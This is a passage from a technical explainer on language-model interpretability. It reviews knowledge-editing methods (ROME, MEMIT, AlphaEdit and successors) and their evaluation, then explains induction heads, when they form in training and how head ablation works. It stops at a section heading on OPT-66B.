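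In the two-neuron layer, the choice of λ decides which facts survive.

| Key | Wanted | Two ROME edits in turn | MEMIT formula, λ = 0.5 | MEMIT formula, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | Paris | (4.6, 1.4), Seattle | (1.87, 2.55), Paris | (2.71, 1.86), Seattle |
| (0, 1), the second landmark | Seattle | (3, 1), Seattle | (2.03, 1.41), Seattle | (1.14, 1.57), Paris |
| (1, 0), common in ordinary text | Seattle | (1.6, 0.4), Seattle | (−0.17, 1.13), Paris | (1.57, 0.29), Seattle |

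With a low λ, both edits succeed but the common key's output flips, while a high λ preserves that output but makes both edits fail. Two neurons are too few to make both edits and preserve the common key. A GPT-J layer has 16,384 neurons and therefore far more room, but the trade-off remains. Raising λ in GPT-J preserved more of the model's original behaviour but made the edits less effective, and the best overall score came at a λ of around 10,000.

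MEMIT also spreads its changes across several layers, since smaller changes should do less damage. To choose the layers in GPT-J, the group traced 501 facts and repeated the severing experiment they had run on GPT-2 XL. Severing the MLPs at the subject's last token made a large difference up to layer 8, so they chose layers 3 to 8.

For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state z at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and z, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. Each edit changes the inputs to the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes the hidden states before editing the next layer.

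Editing more layers improved efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. Editing late MLP layers or attention worked considerably worse. These results are useful for choosing where to edit GPT-J but, as the results of Hase and colleagues suggest, they don't show that layers 3 to 8 stored the old facts.

### Results up to 10,000 edits

The group inserted false statements from CounterFact into GPT-J in batches of 17 different sizes, from 1 to 10,000 statements. MEND worked for one fact, but its performance declined rapidly from 6 and it stopped working entirely before 1,000. ROME, run repeatedly, did well up to 10 facts and began to degrade at 32. For small batches, ROME generalised to paraphrases better than MEMIT but disturbed neighbouring facts slightly more. MEMIT performed best on large batches.

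| Method, 10,000 edits | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 22.4 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 67.6 | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 293.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, no edit | 23.7 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 620.4 |
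| MEMIT on GPT-NeoX-20B | 82.0 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 606.4 |

MEND keeps its high neighbourhood score because it leaves the model almost unchanged. ROME scores near 50% on all three tests, which is what a model would get by guessing, since each test compares two answers. ROME's overall score is therefore misleading, as it is more than twice that of the untouched GPT-J. The damage is clearer on zsRE, where the right answer must be the model's top prediction. After ROME's edits, accuracy on unrelated facts there fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT kept it at 26.6% and inserted 96.7% of the facts.

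MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME, 29 minutes for fine-tuning and 98 seconds for MEND. In a small practical trial, the group added the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% success on paraphrases.

The GPT-NeoX-20B result shows that a mass edit can work in a model more than three times the size of GPT-J. But the test covered only MEMIT, and only at 10,000 edits, so it can't show whether MEMIT's advantage over other methods grows or shrinks with model size. The group edited layers 6 to 10 without presenting the severing experiment that had justified the choice of layers in GPT-J. They also used different settings and lower numerical precision for the larger model, and any of these differences could explain why its paraphrase score is 6.4 points lower than GPT-J's.

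Another problem with the comparison on GPT-J is that MEMIT received its 10,000 facts in one batch, while ROME received them one after another. New facts arrive over time, so a practical editor would have to work on a model it had already edited.

### Editing the same model again and again

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested this in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* by editing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. As the edits accumulated, they checked two things that CounterFact's scores don't measure: whether the model still recalled its earlier edits, and whether it could still do four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

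As ROME edits accumulated, almost every new edit still succeeded, but neighbouring facts, earlier edits and task performance slowly deteriorated. After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, a single edit broke the model. Nearly all the facts inserted so far were lost, the model failed the language tasks, and new edits soon stopped working too. Testing only the latest edit would not have revealed a problem until shortly before this collapse.

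Gupta and colleagues called the edit that finally broke the model a disabling edit. Such edits did just as much damage when applied first, to a fresh model, and they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The team used them as part of its case that ROME has a fundamental limitation, but *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, traced them to inconsistent handling of keys in ROME's code. Corrected versions kept downstream performance over long runs of edits, with slightly lower efficacy. The code is a less likely explanation for the gradual damage.

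MEMIT has no single disabling edits of this kind, and it forgot roughly a third as many earlier facts as ROME. But GPT-J still broke down after about 1,400 MEMIT edits made one at a time. It had kept its performance on the language tasks until then, whereas GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases well before it collapsed. The team attributes both the earlier losses and the collapse to the edited layers gradually drifting away from the weights that the rest of the network was trained with. The weight measurements fit this explanation, since the distance from the original layer grows slowly and then jumps at collapse.

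### Damage to related facts

A single successful edit can also harm the model's reasoning about other things, which weight drift doesn't explain. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged around a ring in three different orders. Each fact states which entity lies a given number of steps, from one to four, clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of those orders, which gives 24 relations. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, and its hidden states came to mirror the rings.

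An edit then changed one fact, for example the entity that follows number 123. Because the relations depend on one another, a consistent model would have to change its answers about other entities too. ROME often got the model to give the new answer but distorted the ring, sometimes until it was unrecognizable. The farther the new answer was from the old one, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did at recall and inference. The team calls this representation shattering and found similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

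The neighbourhood test checks a model's answers to a list of prompts for damage, but not the structure that lets the model infer one fact from others. If hidden states represent entities by their place in a shared structure, an edit may have no separate record to overwrite. That would count against the view that a layer stores facts separately, even when the model gives the desired answer to the edited prompt. But the artificial world probably exaggerates the danger, because each entity's position in it constrains all the others, while changing a footballer's playing position contradicts much less.

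### AlphaEdit's protected directions

MEMIT trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the trade-off by restricting the edit to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer gives exactly the same output as before for every key in K₀.

To find such changes, they collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a pattern of neuron activity that hardly occurs in the sample. They keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01, place them in the columns of U, and form the projection P = UUᵀ. The update is

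Δ = R K₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix. P keeps the change within the unused directions, and the Kₚ term discourages it from disturbing previous edits. In the two-neuron layer, ordinary text uses both neurons, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could change nothing. It depends on real layers having spare directions.

The main test applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

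| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, no edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

MEMIT worked well on GPT-J but poorly on Llama 3, and AlphaEdit made up most of the difference. Llama 3 also maintained its scores on six general tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas older methods had brought them close to zero after 2,000.

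Llama 3's neighbourhood score fell by more than 21 points under AlphaEdit, even though Fang and colleagues prove that preserved knowledge stays unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and it holds only approximately for them because the eigenvalues it ignores are small but not zero. It doesn't cover a neighbouring subject whose key lies partly outside the sample. AlphaEdit is a clear improvement as a tool, but its successful edits are less informative about where a model stores facts, because it is designed to write new facts where the old ones are not.

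### Asking an edited model a question

None of these scores measures whether the edited model answers correctly when it generates the text itself, which a user would care about. CounterFact compares the probabilities of two given answers. Many later studies check the answer's tokens but use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test provides "Wilhelm Conrad" before checking for "Röntgen", even if the model would have started with another name. The test also cuts the answer off at the correct length.

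In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the model write until it stopped and had another language model judge the result. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited only facts that the model had got wrong. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5% after a single edit, compared with about 96% under the usual test. ROME and MEMIT scored above that average, at 58.5% and 55.2%, while GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added modules, lowered it.

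The results for Llama 3 8B show how much the test and the number of edits each matter.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in turn, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

Letting the model decide when to stop lowered scores the most. With a plain question as the prompt, MEMIT's score fell from 88.6% to 46.1%, often because the model gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Base models tend to keep generating after a short answer, so part of this drop may be unrelated to editing. But even with task instructions, which help a model stop, the score still fell from 70.4% to 52.9%.

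MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 facts in one batch, as in its original evaluation, but its score under realistic evaluation was still below 30%. By this test, neither ROME nor MEMIT is a practical way to keep a model up to date.

Realistic questions also help show what an edit has changed. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL to answer "The date of birth of Martha Neumark is?" with 1904, but the edited model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. About 70% of their successful zsRE edits failed in this way when they replaced the question with a sentence to complete. Such an edit has taught the model a response to particular wording, which is weak evidence that it found and replaced a stored fact.

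### Knowledge editing in 2025 and 2026

AlphaEdit remains a useful point of comparison because independent researchers have tested it with many more edits than the original paper did. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

| Edits | Llama 3 8B, efficacy | Llama 3 8B, neighbourhood | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, neighbourhood |
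|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, both models had fallen back to the level of guessing. GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan say it may be an artefact of the evaluation, so the exact breaking point is uncertain. The loss of general ability is clearer. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on a reading test from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, which the probability scores did not show. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or the published code was to blame.

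Results on newer model families varied. With 2,000 edits, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 99.8% efficacy and lost only 4 points on neighbouring facts. Efficacy was 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B, and the method had almost no effect on Phi-3. Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may rescale an edit in a way the formula doesn't account for.

Newer methods can reportedly handle much longer runs of edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 15,000 edits to Llama 3, with 87% success on the edited questions, 78% on rephrasings and 98% on unrelated ones. AlphaEdit scored 2% or less on all three. MEMOIR was designed for long sequences of edits, so the comparison favours it, but AlphaEdit's poor result is consistent with the decline that Suresh and Hariharan saw.

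*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest number of edits, with high accuracy through 2 million. The method takes a hidden state and a gradient for each fact, rescales both using running averages over all edits so far, and solves a least-squares problem much like MEMIT's. It can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card. It uses no causal tracing and doesn't require identifying which word is the subject. If its results hold up under realistic questioning, the most scalable editor will be one that works without locating where a fact is stored.

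Other methods leave the weights unchanged. The one in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) retrieves the new fact when a question needs it and lowers the probability of the model's old answer during generation. Work on weight editing also continues, but *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, September 2026) still describes existing methods as prone to overfit the edited prompts and degrade the model's general abilities over repeated edits.

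## Induction heads across model sizes

Induction heads are attention heads that raise the probability of any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers have studied them during training as well as in finished models, whereas causal tracing and model editing are used only on finished models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in two-layer transformers without MLPs. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues, many from the same team at Anthropic, looked for these heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

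### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a model reads "Mira Tolbek smiled. Mira", and each word or full stop is one token. The name is invented, so training can't have taught the model which surname follows "Mira". The model can still predict "Tolbek" by using two attention heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head, which attends one token back at every position and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The hidden state at "Tolbek" then encodes that the previous token was "Mira".

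The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the last token, its query represents "Mira". Its keys are computed from the first head's output, so each key represents the token before its own position.

| Position | Token | Key (the token before) | Matches the query "Mira"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | none | No |
| 2 | Tolbek | Mira | Yes |
| 3 | smiled | Tolbek | No |
| 4 | . | smiled | No |
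| 5 | Mira | . | No |

The only match is at position 2. The head attends there, copies "Tolbek" to the last position and raises its logit.

An induction head needs more than one ordinary attention layer. An attention score depends on the hidden states of the two tokens involved, and a token's hidden state contains no information about what came before it until an earlier head writes it there. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys.

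The mechanism makes a prediction about the weights. Write t(i) for the token at position i, as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Along this path through the model, the attention score from position i to position j and the head's effect on the logits are

score(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ M t(j−1)

change in logits = C t(j)

where M and C are products of the heads' weight matrices with the embedding and unembedding. For induction, M has to give a high score when its two tokens are the same, and C has to raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the score of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones,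 but in the two-layer model's induction heads both matrices had overwhelmingly positive ones. The team had picked out these heads because they composed strongly with an earlier head, but strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the test isn't circular.

This mechanism may also help explain two patterns that Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small. The previous-token head may supply information to later heads, which a plot of its own attention can't show. When the current token hasn't occurred before, an induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing, which may partly explain why the first token received so much attention.

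The two-head account is incomplete even for small models. Elhage and colleagues later fixed a bug in the code behind their composition diagram, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match more than one preceding token. In a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported a more direct test on his group's own two-layer models. The group replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's benefit remained. Attending exactly one token back preserved 99% of the benefit of a previous-token head. For an induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token, preserved about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the benefit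 unexplained.

### A definition based on behaviour

The eigenvalue test relies on multiplying out a model's weights. In a model with MLPs, the information that reaches a head has also passed through nonlinear functions, so no single pair of matrices describes the head fully. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on random tokens that repeat. A head has to meet two conditions:

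- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to when the model reads the same sequence of 25 random tokens four times in a row. The copying score is calculated by applying the unembedding directly to the head's output and comparing the rise in the attended token's logit with the rises for all tokens in the sample. It is scaled from −1 to 1.

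Random tokens make the test strict because only the repetition indicates what comes next. In ordinary text, a head could attend to "Tolbek" just because it resembles a surname and surnames often follow first names.

In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures computed from the weights. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, so for larger models the definition identifies a behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. It also doesn't show what else a head does on ordinary text.

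### The change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models. Twenty-eight were small, with one to six layers, and Anthropic had trained the other six for general use in its research.

| Layers | Parameters (excluding embeddings) | Hidden state width | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13M | 512 | 8 |
| 6 | 42M | 768 | 12 |
| 10 | 200M | 1,280 | 20 |
| 16 | 810M | 2,048 | 32 |
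| 24 | 2.7B | 3,072 | 48 |
| 40 | 13B | 5,120 | 40 |

They wanted to know whether induction heads account for in-context learning. The term often refers to few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains worked examples of a task, but Olsson and colleagues used it for any improvement in prediction as the model reads more text. Their score is

loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, in units called nats. The difference is negative because later tokens are easier to predict, and they report its size.

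Early in training, the score was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. A score of 0.4 nats means the correct token's probability, as a geometric average, is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token in the context as at the 50th, compared with less than 1.2 times before the rise.

Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The loss curve also had a visible bump in that period, the only place where it didn't flatten steadily. The exceptions were one-layer models, which had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

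The team compared the models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the transition, and found two changes that an induction head would produce. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

In the small models, the change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion. But the schedule alone can't explain the change, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and didn't show it. The change also appeared when the team trained small models on books instead of the usual mixture of web pages, books and code.

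Each small model has 200 snapshots, one for about every 50 million tokens, while the six larger models have only 14 or 15 each, with the number of training steps doubling from one snapshot to the next. At about a million tokens per step, successive snapshots of the four smallest of these six models fall at roughly 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. Two changes a billion tokens apart could therefore look simultaneous. Each model also had only one training run, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so agreement across sizes is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs had been independent.

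### Smeared keys and the shared-cause objection

Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that both changes could have a common cause. The transition might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads need this ability, but so might many other mechanisms that use earlier text, and some of those could account for much of the improvement.

They tested the link by changing the architecture so that induction would be easier. In what they call a smeared-key model, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

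k(j) ← σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α, which σ converts to a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is near 0, the key at "Tolbek" is nearly the same as the key of "Mira". One head can then perform induction without the previous-token head normally needed in an earlier layer.

If induction heads are the main mechanism, smeared keys should produce the transition in a one-layer model and make it happen earlier in a deeper one. Both predictions held. The one-layer result also counts against the common-cause explanation, because a one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, yet its in-context learning still improved. But smeared keys also let a head use the preceding token for purposes other than induction, and the models had only one or two layers. Smeared keys are enough to produce the improvement in a small model, but a large model could still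 get much of its improvement from other combinations of heads.

Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation for large models, because these models have many more heads to combine. They rate the overall evidence as weaker for large models than for small ones.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
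| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team based its causal grades mainly on experiments that removed heads from small models. It did not run these experiments on the six larger models. For large models, it graded the smeared-key evidence separately as weak.

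A rating of "medium" seems generous for the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The larger models clearly contain heads that behave this way, and these heads must help when text repeats. But how much they contribute is inferred from small models and from a coincidence in timing that can't be established precisely with only 15 training snapshots.

### Why the score is nearly the same at every size

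After the transition, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model have almost the same in-context learning score. This is odd because larger models are usually better at using the information in their prompts.

The score measures a difference in loss, so two models can have the same score and very different predictions. In a hypothetical example, a small model has a loss of 3.9 at the 50th token and 3.5 at the 500th, while a large one has losses of 2.4 and 2.0. Both score 0.4, but the small model's losses correspond to a rise in probability from about 2.0% to 3.0%, and the large model's to a rise from about 9.1% to 13.5%.

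Olsson and colleagues found that most of the large models' advantage over small ones arises within the first ten tokens. After that, all models improve by a similar amount. Choosing positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference to this result. One explanation is that large models have learned more in training and need less context to identify the kind of text.

It is unclear why the later improvement is so similar across model sizes. A large model's remaining errors are presumably harder to remove, so reducing them by the same amount may require more sophisticated mechanisms. It would then be a coincidence that the large model's greater ability so closely offsets the greater difficulty. Alternatively, as Olsson and colleagues suggest, what a model gains from later context may overlap little with what it learns in other ways. The surname "Tolbek" fits this idea, because training could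 not reveal it in advance, but small and large models can both copy it once it has appeared.

If gains like this make up most of the score, its constancy supports the view that the same simple mechanism works at every size. If the balance is a coincidence, other mechanisms may account for most of the score in large models without changing its value. The mechanisms may also change during training, even though the score stays constant for billions of tokens after the transition. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the transition than for the finished model.

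### What changes in larger models

The position of induction heads changes with model size. In small attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In five- or six-layer models with MLPs, most are in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most are in the first half of the network. One possible reason is that later layers in deep models use the output of induction heads, which would require the heads to come early.

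The scores also separate heads less cleanly in the larger models. Those with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that score high on prefix matching but negative on copying. These heads attend to the token that induction would predict and then lower its probability. A count based on attention alone would have included them, but they don't meet the definition of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues left their purpose as an open question.

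Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model pass the test on random tokens and also do something more abstract. The team presented three examples.

| Head | Layer, out of 40 | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word, even where the word order differed. The head had a low copying score and did not always directly raise the logit of the right translation. The team guesses that later layers process its output further.

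To test the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues invented a task in which each line contains two words and a number. A month and an animal get 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. Before predicting the number, the head attended mostly to earlier lines of the same type and often ignored lines that matched on only one of the two words. About 65% of its attention went to the correct positions, compared with roughly 25% for attention spread evenly over lines of all four types. They give the head's layer as 8 in their table and 26 in the text, in both the web and PDF versions. The difference matters a little because most induction heads in this model are in the first half of the network, and layer 26 is outside it.

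The two-head mechanism could extend to such cases. If earlier layers represent "temple" in English and French by similar vectors, a head that matches and copies those vectors would translate instead of repeating. On random tokens, which have no meaning to match, the same head would copy literally. Olsson and colleagues also consider the possibility that a single head copies literally when it reads token embeddings and performs the more abstract behaviour when it reads the output of earlier layers. They did not test either explanation, and three chosen heads cannot show how common this behaviour is. The examples establish that induction heads in a large model can do more than copy, but not that such heads account for most of the model's in-context learning.

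### GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and a different mechanism

Anthropic's models are private. The best early check on public models came from Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, in another comment published with the study. He applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using computing resources from EleutherAI, and found likely induction heads in both families, mostly from the middle layers onwards. His examples were head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL (44% of the way through the network) and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B (38%). When he repeated the first paragraph of a Harry Potter passage, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed its match in the first.

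The behaviour therefore isn't peculiar to Anthropic's models or data, but the mechanism may differ. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another mechanism for induction heads in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic and which uses the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream.

In "Mira Tolbek smiled. Mira", a head in an earlier layer attends from the last token to the first "Mira" and copies its position, 1, into the current hidden state. The induction head's query then shifts this position forward by one, so it matches the token at position 2, "Tolbek". This mechanism, called pointer arithmetic, uses a head that finds earlier copies of the same token to change the query, whereas the standard mechanism uses a previous-token head to change the keys.

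Both mechanisms give the induction head the same attention pattern and output, so both pass the behavioural test. But they depend on different earlier heads, so an intervention on the previous-token head could disrupt one without affecting the other.

Anthropic's models can't use this form of pointer arithmetic because they don't put position information in the residual stream. Neither can GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia, which use rotary encoding. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT do add position vectors to the residual stream. Induction heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter Anthropic model and in GPT-Neo-2.7B could therefore have the same scores but work differently. Lieberum's replication shows that the pattern recurs, but not which mechanism produces it.

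### When and why induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) later examined the timing more precisely in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes (sequences per training step) and context sizes (tokens per sequence), and also used Pythia checkpoints for models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted straight segments to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the point where induction heads begin to form.

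Bigger batches and longer contexts both made the heads appear after fewer training steps. Model size had no significant effect once these two settings were taken into account. The fitted formula is

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C the context size. Multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens:

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With bigger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens. For Pythia, the formula predicts about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, which falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Pythia's early checkpoints make this comparison possible. OLMo has thousands of checkpoints, but the first after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, when the transition has probably finished.

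Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and results varied little across three random seeds. Some of this correlation arises because both counts include the number of tokens per step, which the experiments varied widely. The evidence on model size is also narrower for the largest models, since all Pythia models use the same batch and context sizes.

The formula doesn't exactly fit Anthropic's models. Their small models used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, which implies batches of roughly 128 sequences. For these settings, the formula predicts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw it at 1 to 3 billion. The gap could arise because contexts of 8,192 tokens lie outside the range used to fit the formula, because Anthropic raised the learning rate slowly, or because the two groups measured the transition differently.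 Still, the dependence on training settings could explain why models of very different sizes went through the change together in Anthropic's study, since they shared most of those settings early in training.

A model may never form induction heads at all. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Lieberum had found that models could easily learn induction with a context of only four tokens, but he used synthetic data, and he suspected that the limit depended on the data and not the model. The newer experiments support his suspicion. Short stretches of ordinary text seldom contain the same pair of tokens twice, so a head that copies from earlier pairs would do little to improve predictions.

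To separate repetition from context length, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch and context sizes and selected training text by how much of it contained repeated token pairs. No induction heads formed when 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair. Higher proportions produced stronger heads but did not clearly change when in training they appeared. On data generated from tables of which token follows which, whether induction heads formed depended mostly on how often pairs repeated and how consistently a recurring token was followed by the same next token. Near the boundary between heads forming and not forming, other properties also mattered, such as how unevenly the data used the available tokens.

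These results explain why induction heads form but don't settle what role they play in large models. Natural text repeats itself enough to make copying useful, so nearly any transformer with at least two layers and an ordinary context length will learn to do it, whether copying accounts for most of the model's in-context learning or a small part. Aoyama and colleagues' main behavioural test was recall on repeated random tokens, which is close to the definition of an induction head and doesn't measure in-context learning more broadly. They also found no simple benefit from forming the heads sooner, since the final loss did not consistently rise or fall with when they formed.

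The answer may also depend on what is meant by in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, which found that few-shot learning relies on a different set of heads, those that supply function vectors. Olsson and colleagues' score measures how loss falls over hundreds of tokens of ordinary text, and repeated names and phrases could account for much of that fall. A model could rely on induction heads for "Tolbek" and on other heads to infer from three examples that it should name a country's capital.

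## Removing attention heads from large models

If induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model should lose much of that ability without them. Researchers test this by ablation, which means running the model with a head removed and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Olsson and colleagues describe two ways to remove a head. In one, called full ablation, the experimenter replaces the head's output with zeros and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Later heads then receive different inputs, which can change both where they attend and what they copy.

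In a pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter first runs the intact model and saves every head's attention weights. The experimenter then runs the model again with one head's output set to zero, but makes all heads use the saved weights. Removing the head can then change what later heads copy, but not where they attend.

Full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation can give opposite results for the same head. In "Mira Tolbek smiled. Mira", the induction head attends to "Tolbek" because a previous-token head has recorded that "Mira" came before it. Fully ablating the previous-token head would disrupt this attention and make the model less likely to predict "Tolbek". After a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head would still attend to "Tolbek", so the previous-token head would seem unimportant.

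In a model without MLPs, a pattern-preserving ablation is easy to interpret. Each head is linear once its attention weights are fixed, so removing one subtracts its terms from the logits, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. MLPs complicate this because removing a head might push neurons outside their usual range and damage predictions even if the head played no real role in them. Conversely, an MLP might normally use two heads but work almost as well with one, which would hide the importance of both.

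Redundant heads can mask each other's importance even without MLPs. In an invented example, two heads each add 3 to the logit of "Tolbek", which would otherwise tie with one other candidate. With both heads, the probability of "Tolbek" is 99.8%. Removing either head lowers it only to 95.3%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The final layer normalisation can add to this masking by rescaling what remains.

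### Ablations in Anthropic's small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from small models at many points in training. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads from the start of the sudden change in training onward. Removing these heads also tended to reverse the changes in prediction that occurred during that change. The results were similar in small models with MLPs, but the team considered them only suggestive evidence about the main mechanism because MLPs and redundancy made them harder to interpret.

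Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, which is the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from earlier text. Damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute, so a worse model can have a higher score.

Since the team had no ablations for its six larger models, outside researchers supplied the first evidence of this kind at scale.

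### Removing most of the heads in OPT-66B

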